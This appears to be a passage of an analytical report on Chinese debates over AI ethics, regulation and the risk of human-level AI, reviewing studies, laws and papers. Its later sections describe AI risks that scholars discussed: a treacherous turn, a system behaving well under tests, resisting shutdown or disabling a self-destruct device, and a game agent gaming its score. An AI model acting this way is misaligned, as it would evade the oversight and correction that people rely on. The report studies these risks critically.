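| Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% |

Academics, journalists and companies wrote most of the WeChat posts, and their habit of asking who is liable when a system fails or who may hold a patient's data explains much of what the posts discussed. A run of medical ethics papers in 2020 made health care the most discussed application on WeChat. Zhihu users discussed work most, and some reasoned along Marxist lines that if machines replaced the workers, nobody would have wages to buy what the machines made. People on both platforms also worried about inequality. The sociologist Du Junfei, for example, wrote on WeChat about a 94-year-old woman whose family had to carry her to the bank and manoeuvre her into position for its face-recognition system.

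Mao and Shi-Kupfer also conclude that Zhihu users cared more than WeChat users about the future of humanity, but their percentages show a slightly higher share on WeChat. They call jobs the second most common concern on Zhihu, at 11.7%, yet give no higher figure for any other concern. Either the top concern has no printed figure, or the 9.1% for humanity is a misprint. Their other evidence does support the conclusion. Almost two-thirds of Zhihu posts discussed AI in general or philosophical terms, against 45% on WeChat, and Zhihu users often cited *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*.

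The two groups also wanted different remedies. On WeChat, 31.2% of recommendations were for laws, regulations or standards. On Zhihu, the most common recommendation, at 28.3%, was that people adapt by learning new skills. But only 14.2% of Zhihu posts recommended anything, so that share is about 15 of 53 recommendations. This is too few to support Mao and Shi-Kupfer's suggestion that the preference for learning new skills reflects Chinese philosophical traditions.

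### An earlier study that found little criticism

A 2020 study, discussed by Zhu and by Mao and Shi-Kupfer, seems to contradict this picture. Its researchers used software to sort about 140,000 articles on AI published between 2015 and 2018 on WeChat and the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. They found much the same enthusiasm for AI's economic potential in both places and little critical debate, though they had expected WeChat to challenge the official view.

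Zhu suggests that the studies may have looked at different platforms, or that discussion of ethics grew quickly in between. The platforms cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies included WeChat. Timing is a more plausible explanation, since many of Zhu's own results date from 2020. But the biggest difference is in what the researchers searched for. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for ethics and left out plain news, so they were bound to find more worry. Even if all 395 of their WeChat posts had been in the earlier collection, they would have made up less than 0.3% of it, too little to have much effect on the main themes that software would find.

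Both findings can be true, because the lively debate about ethics was part of a much larger and mostly positive discussion about business. The percentages from WeChat and Zhihu cover only people who had already chosen to write about ethics, so they cannot measure how worried the public was.

### What they seldom discussed

Fewer than half of Zhu's articles mentioned a real case, and most of those cases were foreign. Google came up 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21. The Chinese companies mentioned most were ByteDance with 8, Momo with 7 and Baidu with 5. There were plenty of Chinese cases to draw on. In 2016 a student, Wei Zexi, died after a dubious treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. Schools had tried out headbands that track pupils' brainwaves, and Megvii, the face-recognition company, had caused an outcry with a video of a system for monitoring faces and emotions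 in schools. WeChat authors who wrote about bias also took most of their examples from abroad, such as an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men. The main exception was unfair pricing by Chinese platforms.

Scholars wrote even less about the state's own uses of AI. Zhu found very little on face recognition for surveillance or on social credit. Scholars who did discuss surveillance treated it as a privacy issue, and very few of them used the word 自由 (freedom).

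Censorship is one possible explanation, since Chinese platforms delete posts and the government pays people to steer discussion. Scholars may also censor themselves. Zhu quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, who wrote that neither the public nor the government much welcomed intellectuals who criticise society's problems. Censors later removed her article. Journals may also have rejected such papers. Other possible explanations are less political. The foreign cases were famous, and Chinese scholars read a great deal of Western work on AI ethics. The search terms may also have missed relevant papers, because a lawyer writing about police cameras might use neither "AI" nor "ethics".

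*Scrutinizing Algorithms* (2024) examines 23 Chinese press investigations that circulated on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. The reporters were harsh about private platforms, accusing them of overcharging customers and exhausting workers. They hardly ever examined the public sector, and tended to portray the state as the protector. Journalists could therefore criticise Chinese companies in print, at least by then, but not the state. Political pressure is thus a good explanation for the silence about surveillance, but a weaker one for the journals' preference for Google over Baidu.

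Researchers cannot tell from the data why an article is missing. The author may have held it back, an editor or a censor may have blocked it, or nobody may have wanted to write it. To find out, they would need rejected manuscripts, deleted posts or frank interviews with editors.

### Why the principles had so little force

The Chinese principles of 2019 carried no penalties. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, has the fullest account of what this meant in practice. It acknowledges that every country has a gap between principles and practice, but considers the gap particularly wide in China because the Communist Party sees AI as a means of governing and ranks political security above individual rights. By that reasoning, the Party can sincerely want AI to be harmless for most people while using it to track Uighurs in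 Xinjiang, whom it regards as a threat.

The companies also have an incentive to sell surveillance tools. The government supports them and is often a major customer, so a firm that refused would lose money and official goodwill. Megvii had a seat on the Governance Expert Committee, published its own principles and set up an ethics committee to investigate complaints, though one of its listed foreign members said he had never joined. MERICS also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

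Surveillance explains only part of the gap. In health care, regulators had issued about a dozen policies and standards on AI, but ethics committees had no authority over most developers because these were technology firms, not hospitals. Many countries have regulatory holes of this kind. Some firms had also put off costly checks that nobody required.

### Four documents from 2021

In 2021 official bodies tried to close the gap by turning the principles into more practical guidance and by passing rules that companies had to obey.

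| Document | Date | Main duty | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper on trustworthy AI | July 2021 | Companies should build reliability, explainability and data protection into each stage of a system's life | No |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Passed August 2021, in force November 2021 | Anyone handling personal data needs consent or another legal basis | Yes |
| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | September 2021 | People should be able to refuse, leave or halt an AI system | No |
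| Rules on recommendation algorithms | Draft August 2021, signed December 2021, in force March 2022 | Platforms must let users switch off recommendations, and register influential algorithms | Yes |

The white paper, by a think tank under the industry ministry and a research arm of the retailer JD.com, treated the principles as engineering requirements that a developer could test for. The Governance Expert Committee wrote the Ethical Norms. In 2019 the committee had called for controllable AI without saying who must be able to stop it. The Ethical Norms gave people the right to suspend an AI system's operation at any time, but there was still no penalty for a company that ignored the norms.

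The privacy law has penalties, including fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. Its main weakness is its treatment of the state. MERICS noted that the draft would cover government bodies too, but that officials could always invoke national security or the public interest. After the law passed, Mao and Shi-Kupfer judged that it put no constraints on the government's use of AI.

The algorithm rules mix consumer rights with censorship. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, lists a ban on unreasonable price discrimination and a right to an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights. The rules also require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust lists of trending topics to fit official values. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023) calls information control a central goal of these rules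 and the two sets that followed.

A lawsuit shows why people wanted more than the courts could give them. In 2019 Guo Bing, a professor, sued Hangzhou Safari Park, which had told visitors to register their faces. On 20 November 2020 a district court ordered the park to delete his photographs, according to China Justice Observer, and on 9 April 2021 a higher court ordered it to delete his fingerprints too. Sixth Tone reported that Guo was awarded just over 1,000 yuan in compensation and had hoped to deter other venues. The judges treated the case as a dispute over one contract. Shen (2021) pointed out in *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* that they did not examine whether the park could keep turning away customers who refused to give facial data.

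### How delivery riders got a clause of their own

Food delivery was the clearest case of complaints leading to rules. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost 98% of a delivery market with about six million riders. Their algorithms assigned orders, set delivery deadlines and determined pay. The deadlines got shorter as the companies competed. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", based on dozens of interviews and on research by Chinese sociologists. The article described riders who ran red lights to avoid fines, and routes that sent them against traffic or through walls.

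*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that the article drew more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month, and that state media joined in the criticism. Meituan gave riders eight more minutes. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes, and many people complained that the company was passing the problem on to its customers. Two months later, Zeng Yi used the platforms as an example in his slides.

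In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set deadlines and to adopt a moderate one. The draft rules on recommendation algorithms followed in August, with a clause requiring platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when an algorithm sets their schedules. In its later filing with the government's new algorithm registry, Meituan said its system calculates four possible delivery times and displays the longest. An engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, but Sheehan also found anecdotal evidence that the work was still gruelling. The authorities did not want to hear from the riders directly, and police detained several who organised strikes.

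### Whether the debate caused the rules

Scholars called for laws in 2020, and the government introduced them in 2021. Zhu raises the possibility that the calls led to the laws but does not claim it, because the government was also tightening its control over technology companies at the time.

The academic debate came too late to have caused the algorithm rules as a whole. Sheehan traces them to the Party's quarrel with Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that chose stories by algorithm. In December 2016 its founder said the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* replied within weeks that algorithms made editors even more necessary, and in 2018 regulators had the app removed from app stores for three weeks. By 2019 the internet regulator had asked the industry alliance behind the Joint Pledge to study recommendation algorithms, while only three of Zhu's 328 search results date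 from before that year. The Party would very probably have regulated these algorithms without the articles.

The clause on workers, by contrast, has no obvious connection with controlling the news. Advisers who helped to draft the rules told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted it. Advisers may like to present their government as responsive, but the July instructions support their account, because they deal with the same complaints as the article, including deadlines, low pay and missing insurance. The timing also helped, as the political mood was turning against the big platforms, and Beijing began its campaign against them late in 2020. Sheehan and Du think the article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier.

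Other similarities between the debate and the rules are weaker evidence. Scholars had warned about monopolies, and the final text forbids platforms to use algorithms for monopolistic practices. But that provision was missing from the August draft, and Sheehan attributes it to the antitrust regulator, which became a co-signatory before the final version. Scholars had also often complained about unfair pricing, which the rules ban, but so had consumers. On the privacy law, MERICS credits years of consumer anger with pushing regulators towards stricter data rules. This is plausible, but unlike Sheehan, MERICS offers no testimony from drafters.

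Complaints about the riders' working conditions had the best-documented effect on the rules, but the content studies barely cover them. Zhu's list has a heading for unemployment but none for working conditions, and the discussions of work that Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe were mainly about whether AI would replace people. Few people who were angry about the riders' treatment would have thought to search for "AI ethics".

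## The argument over human-level AI and the survival of humanity

A few Chinese scientists and philosophers worried about strong AI, a term that covers both AGI and superintelligence in Chinese texts of the period. They argued over whether anyone could build it, whether anyone should try, and whether humanity would survive it.

### Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun

Many Chinese readers came across the subject in February 2015, when a translation of a blog post on superintelligence by Tim Urban, a politics graduate, spread on WeChat. Wang Weilian (2015) asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), published in the China Computer Federation's magazine, whether the theory that machines will overtake humans was science or junk. He complained that Urban's hand-drawn charts had no sources or real data behind them.

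Two leading researchers took up the question in the same magazine in early 2018. Zhou Zhihua's article appeared in January, and Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied in February. Zhou had recently become the first Chinese scientist to hold fellowships in five major AI-related associations, according to Nanjing University's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), which Huang wrote with six colleagues, summarises both articles. By its account, Zhou wrote that progress was coming from narrow, or weak, AI, which handles one kind of task, and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at strong AI. He advised against actively researching it. Huang answered that humanity would not be satisfied with weak AI, that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence, and that great scientific puzzles such as consciousness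 were still unsolved.

Zhou was probably right about the field in 2018, but researchers can produce things they were not aiming for. Language models began as programs for predicting words and turned out to be useful for many other tasks. His advice to leave strong AI alone doesn't depend on his forecast and is arguably the stronger part of his case, but it restrains only those who accept it. In a 2017 interview, he had also compared AI to the aeroplane, which imitates birds without replacing them and cannot give birth to "little airplanes". People who fear superintelligence have in mind a machine that could reproduce by designing its own successors.

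Huang's reply also has a gap. Even if nobody can stop strong AI from being developed eventually, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry it along. Many countries forbid human cloning, for example, though scientists would learn something from it. Huang had been optimistic for some time. In a 2015 newspaper article, which the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes, he found no fundamental barrier to a machine "super brain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humans, but admitted that it might turn out to be an angel or a devil.

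Of the two men, only the one who expected strong AI wanted to pursue it. The other thought the field was not heading there and wanted to leave it alone, and neither had yet explained how to make it safe.

### Zhao Tingyang's conditions for superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed safety conditions in a long 2018 essay, which Ding summarises in English in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*. Zhao also worried about nearer-term problems, including driverless cars, unemployment, AI weapons and people growing estranged from one another. But he regarded superintelligence as an existential risk, a risk to the survival of humanity, and wanted three conditions met.

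The first was practically unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that humans and machines would not have to compete for it. Even with unlimited energy, a superintelligence might compete with humans for land or materials, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who could switch it off.

Zhao also wanted engineers to build a kind of bomb into an AI system that would destroy it if it tried to modify its own programming. This is technically difficult because a system that learns is always changing, so the device would have to distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones. A superintelligence might also disable the device, or leave its own program alone and write a new one elsewhere.

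As his last condition, Zhao thought superintelligence required a politics like that of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), his well-known theory of a world order that would include every country. This was reasonable, since rival states would be tempted to leave out the bomb if it slowed them down. But a world that could agree on such an order would already have solved much of the problem, and Zhao's other two safeguards depend on the world reaching that agreement before superintelligence is built.

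Zhao was unusual among Chinese philosophers in taking the prospect so seriously. An essay in the magazine Noema reports that many of them do not believe machines will exceed human intelligence. Others thought the question was badly framed. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan Wei (2021) argued from a Marxist position that AI's benefits and risks come from how it is used, which depends on a society's mode of production. This is a reasonable account of lost jobs and overworked delivery riders, but it is less helpful for a machine that nobody can control, which would be as dangerous to a socialist country as to a capitalist one.

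### Destructive knowledge and goals without consciousness

In August 2020, the *Journal of Engineering Studies* published two long articles on major technological risks by researchers at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both articles received funding from the same institute project on the social risks of technology.

Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Technological Risks and the Crisis of Human Safety"), built his argument on a concept he had introduced in 1999, 致毁知识, or knowledge that enables destruction. He meant the core principles and techniques behind weapons or products that could cause a devastating disaster, such as nuclear fission and gene editing. He started from four assumptions:

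- the benefits of an advanced technology cannot cancel out its harms, as nuclear medicine cannot make up for a nuclear war;
- people can destroy weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them;
- knowledge tends to find a use, especially when rivals may use it first;
- research feeds on itself and never stops.

Liu Yidong concluded from these that the danger accumulates until a catastrophe is bound to happen, unless humanity changes course. This conclusion is too strong, because new knowledge also produces vaccines, detectors and better locks. If these reduced the yearly risk fast enough, humanity could escape disaster indefinitely. To support his conclusion, Liu would have to show that defences always lag behind new dangers.

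He began by listing ten gaps in humanity's defences. For example, laws differ between countries. When American rules prevented a team from creating a baby with three genetic parents, the team carried out the procedure in Mexico. Responsible behaviour is not enough either, because Otto Hahn was doing respectable science when he discovered fission.

As a remedy, he proposed strict licensing for scientists working on strong AI, synthetic biology or gene editing. Anyone who broke the rules would lose their licence and be banned for life from working or publishing in the field. Every publication in a high-risk field would carry a code proving that its author had a licence, and anything without a valid code would be deleted. But this scheme is itself a law, and he had just argued that laws cannot reach every laboratory, hacker or ship on the high seas. He wanted the United Nations to help make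 the rules uniform, but he also thought that countries rarely correct a big mistake unless they all expect to gain. The scheme would also give whoever issued the codes a powerful tool of censorship.

Liu Yidong knew the Western literature and was not very impressed by it. He praised the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for defining existential risk, but criticized a 2017 report by Bostrom's institute for recommending more cooperation without examining the flaws in the Western model of development. Most of his own examples of reckless competition were American, although China's 2017 plan was also competitive.

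In the same issue, Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), argued that AI risk should be a research field of its own. Scholars usually treated it as a branch of ethics, and he thought this made the danger seem less serious, because ethical codes sound like recommendations. Researchers in the new field would begin by asking what harm a technology could do, set red lines for research, and look for penalties that governments could enforce.

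Wang Yanyu's most useful contribution was a distinction between two kinds of strong AI. He dismissed "strong AI1", a machine that wakes up one day and decides to take control, as a philosophical idea, because neuroscientists do not know how consciousness arises. "Strong AI2" would only need to form new goals and act on them. He thought it likely to appear, given enough time, and described seven routes to it:

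1. People release semi-autonomous machines into society and gradually let them decide everything.
2. AI systems learn from one another.
3. Devices learn directly from their users, without passing through a central system.
4. A system improves its own code.
5. A system's behaviour drifts when it meets unfamiliar situations.
6. A "seed AI" develops its own framework of goals.
7. Researchers combine AI with living tissue or artificial brains.

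His evidence for these was uneven. One example was a robot that twice tried to leave its laboratory in 2016, which is weak evidence that it had formed a goal. A stronger example in his article is a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting points, crashing and catching fire, because that scored better than racing. The program had no new goal and was still pursuing the score its designers had given it, which means that a system could become dangerous without meeting even Wang Yanyu's modest definition of strong AI.

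### The Peking University paper of 2021

The longest technical treatment was the paper in which Huang summarised his exchange with Zhou. It appeared on 1 June 2021 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state academy that advises the government. Liu Yuqing was the first author. The co-authors included Huang, who was the dean of BAAI and sat on the Governance Expert Committee, and Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI. According to the Chinese version, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), the work was funded by an Academy consulting project on making AI *anquan*, controllable and less dependent on foreign technology. A state body was therefore willing to pay for work on the subject, though probably as a small part of a study about other things.

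Liu Yuqing and colleagues saw three sources of danger. The first is that nobody can interpret the models. If a diagnostic system weighs factors that its users cannot see, they can only estimate its accuracy from statistics, and cannot check whether something else has influenced its objective. The second is that algorithms and hardware are unreliable. A European rocket failed because a number was too large for its hardware to store, and a wrong assumption in trading software contributed to a stock-market crash. The third is that an AGI might develop an autonomous consciousness, rewrite the rules of its own development and improve itself until humans could no longer follow what it was doing.

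The researchers then proposed to assess the risk in three ways:

- **Ability.** They borrowed an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape and the abilities of computers are a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches the skill of designing AI.
- **Motivation.** A weak AI may obey because it has no choice and stop obeying once it is strong. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".
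- **Behaviour.** Humans are like an employer who cannot fully observe an employee. An AGI could adapt its conduct to the test, so good behaviour early on is poor evidence about later.

This is more a list of concerns than a method of assessment, because it has no measurements or thresholds. The point about behaviour also undermines part of the method. If an AGI can behave well on purpose, testers cannot learn its motives by watching it, and the researchers offered no other way to discover them.

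They had more to propose when they came to countermeasures, which they divided between the research stage and the application stage.

| Stage | Proposal | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Make models easier to interpret, by studying the brain, the mathematics of deep learning and "meta-learning" (learning how to learn) | A system that learns how to learn may be harder to interpret |
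| Research | Restrict an AGI's actions with explicit rules, monitor it and interrupt it when it departs from human values | It may behave well until nobody can interrupt it |
| Research | Standardise designs, training methods, data and security guarantees | Nobody yet knows which design is safe |
| Application | Guard against deepfakes, design errors and faulty outside components | These are mostly problems of ordinary AI |
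| Application | Choose the AGI's motives in advance | Rules cannot cover every case, and motives may change as it grows more capable |
| Application | Give it human values | This may require simulating a whole human brain |

They also recommended international cooperation and the training of more specialists.

Much of this comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Liu Yuqing and colleagues took from it the treacherous turn and all four of its methods for choosing an AI's motives. A designer can specify the motives directly, limit the AI's ambitions, start with a system that already has acceptable motives and make it cleverer, or specify a process by which the AI works out the right standards for itself. They repeated his warning about an AI that is told to make people smile and does so by stimulating their facial muscles. Simulating a brain and designing a "controlled" explosion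 of intelligence are also Bostrom's ideas. They added mostly engineering, including using trusted computing (a way of checking that a computer is behaving as expected) to monitor AGI, and the long list of things to standardise. Their interest in imitating the brain reflects Huang's research, and four of the paper's 23 references are to his work.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper uses "consciousness" both for something researchers should develop and for a source of danger. It also notes that the researchers call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil values, then say almost immediately that recreating human values would be extremely difficult. The researchers also contradict themselves by concluding that AGI should serve humans passively and not learn on its own initiative, after recommending that it be based on learning how to learn.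 Nine months earlier, Wang Yanyu's article had offered a way to clear up the confusion about consciousness, since a machine with harmful goals is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

Still, the paper was frank for its time and place. The researchers wrote that if AI reached an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and admitted that Chinese universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the safety of AGI. They did not suggest stopping development. Huang had argued in 2018 for pursuing strong AI, and in 2021 he and his colleagues considered how to survive it.

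### A survey with two majorities

While the paper was going to press, Zeng Yi was putting the same questions to other people in a survey that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Zeng and Sun report 1,032 valid responses in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). About 29% of respondents worked in AI, 27% in other natural sciences and 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other jobs. Overall, 68.41% said strong AI posed an existential risk to humanity, and 77.13% said people should develop it.

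These majorities must overlap. If the same people answered both questions, the smallest possible share who said yes to both is

68.41% + 77.13% − 100% = 45.54%,

or about 470 people. The questions were optional, so the true minimum may be slightly different.

A respondent could consistently believe that strong AI might threaten human survival and that it should be developed. The survey had no question about the size of the risk, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both answer yes. The question about development mentioned no date or safeguards, so many respondents may have meant that strong AI should be developed eventually, once it is safe. The definition of strong AI also covered both human-level AI and superintelligence, and a respondent could easily have pictured a helpful human-level system when answering the question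 about development and a superintelligence when answering the one about risk. Some may have weighed the danger against the benefits respondents listed, which included higher productivity, safer work and scientific discovery. The answers do rule out the possibility that most respondents thought a risk to human survival was enough reason not to build strong AI.

The percentages are a poor guide to opinion in China as a whole. Zeng and Sun published the questionnaire online, shared it through WeChat and friends' groups, and invited experts through BAAI and three professional associations. People who follow an AI researcher on WeChat are likely to be more interested in AI than the general public, and more familiar with Zeng's ideas. Two of the questions were about Zeng's own theme, whether humans and strong AI could live together in harmony.

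The report also contains mistakes. In one passage, 68.51% think humans are willing to live in harmony with strong AI and 68.99% think strong AI can live in harmony with humans, but a later passage swaps the two figures. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but the swap suggests that nobody checked the numbers very carefully.

A more serious problem is that Zeng and Sun used the wrong figure to compare Chinese and foreign timelines for strong AI. The most popular date in their survey was 2050, and the next most popular answer was "after 2120". They added up the shares for all the dates, got 89.08%, and compared this with a foreign survey in which, as they describe it, 90% of AI scholars expected strong AI by about 2109. From this they inferred that Chinese scholars might be less optimistic. But the 89.08% includes everyone who chose "after 2120", even someone who expects strong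 AI in the year 3000, so it is roughly the share who did not answer "never". The comparison required the share who chose 2120 or earlier.

Some respondents may have chosen "after 2120" to avoid saying outright that strong AI was unachievable. Among those working in AI, 87.88% picked a date, but apparently only a little over 76% said strong AI was achievable.

### How marginal the worry was

Chinese scientists seldom raised the subject unless someone asked. Concordia AI, a consultancy that follows AI safety in China, found in 2023 that a few leading experts had voiced fears about advanced AI as early as 2016, and that more academics did so after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Yet before 2023 neither of the country's two main AI conferences, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and BAAI's own, held a session dedicated to the topic. BAAI's conference had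 none even though BAAI had included superintelligence in its 2019 principles and its dean had co-written the 2021 paper. Most of the worries about human agency that Zhu counted were also about other subjects.

The survey's 68.41% does not contradict this, because someone could answer "yes" in Zeng's questionnaire and still fear nuclear war far more. People agree that something is a risk when a questionnaire mentions it much more easily than they think of it unprompted or put it ahead of other dangers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, a later survey of elite Chinese students, found that respondents ranked AI lowest among the existential threats to humanity.

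The few who worried, however, were well placed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traces China's present AI safety association to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Huang and Zeng both advised the government, and an official standards committee had warned in a 2019 white paper that autonomous algorithms might eventually improve themselves. These people could discuss human extinction in state-funded journals, while scholars found it much harder to write about police cameras.

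By 2026 the subject had become respectable. Huang and Zeng had both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Zeng had also signed a statement on the risk of extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Shanghai conference has since held its first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. However, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that humans could lose control of AGI but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it considers such a loss unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. AI has advanced much faster than most of the 2021 respondents expected. Only about three of the roughly sixty distinguished scientists in Zeng's survey thought that autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030, and about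 thirteen thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly. AI agents now finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They do not yet match people at everything, as the survey's definition of strong AI requires, but 2050 no longer looks like an early date for reaching that level.
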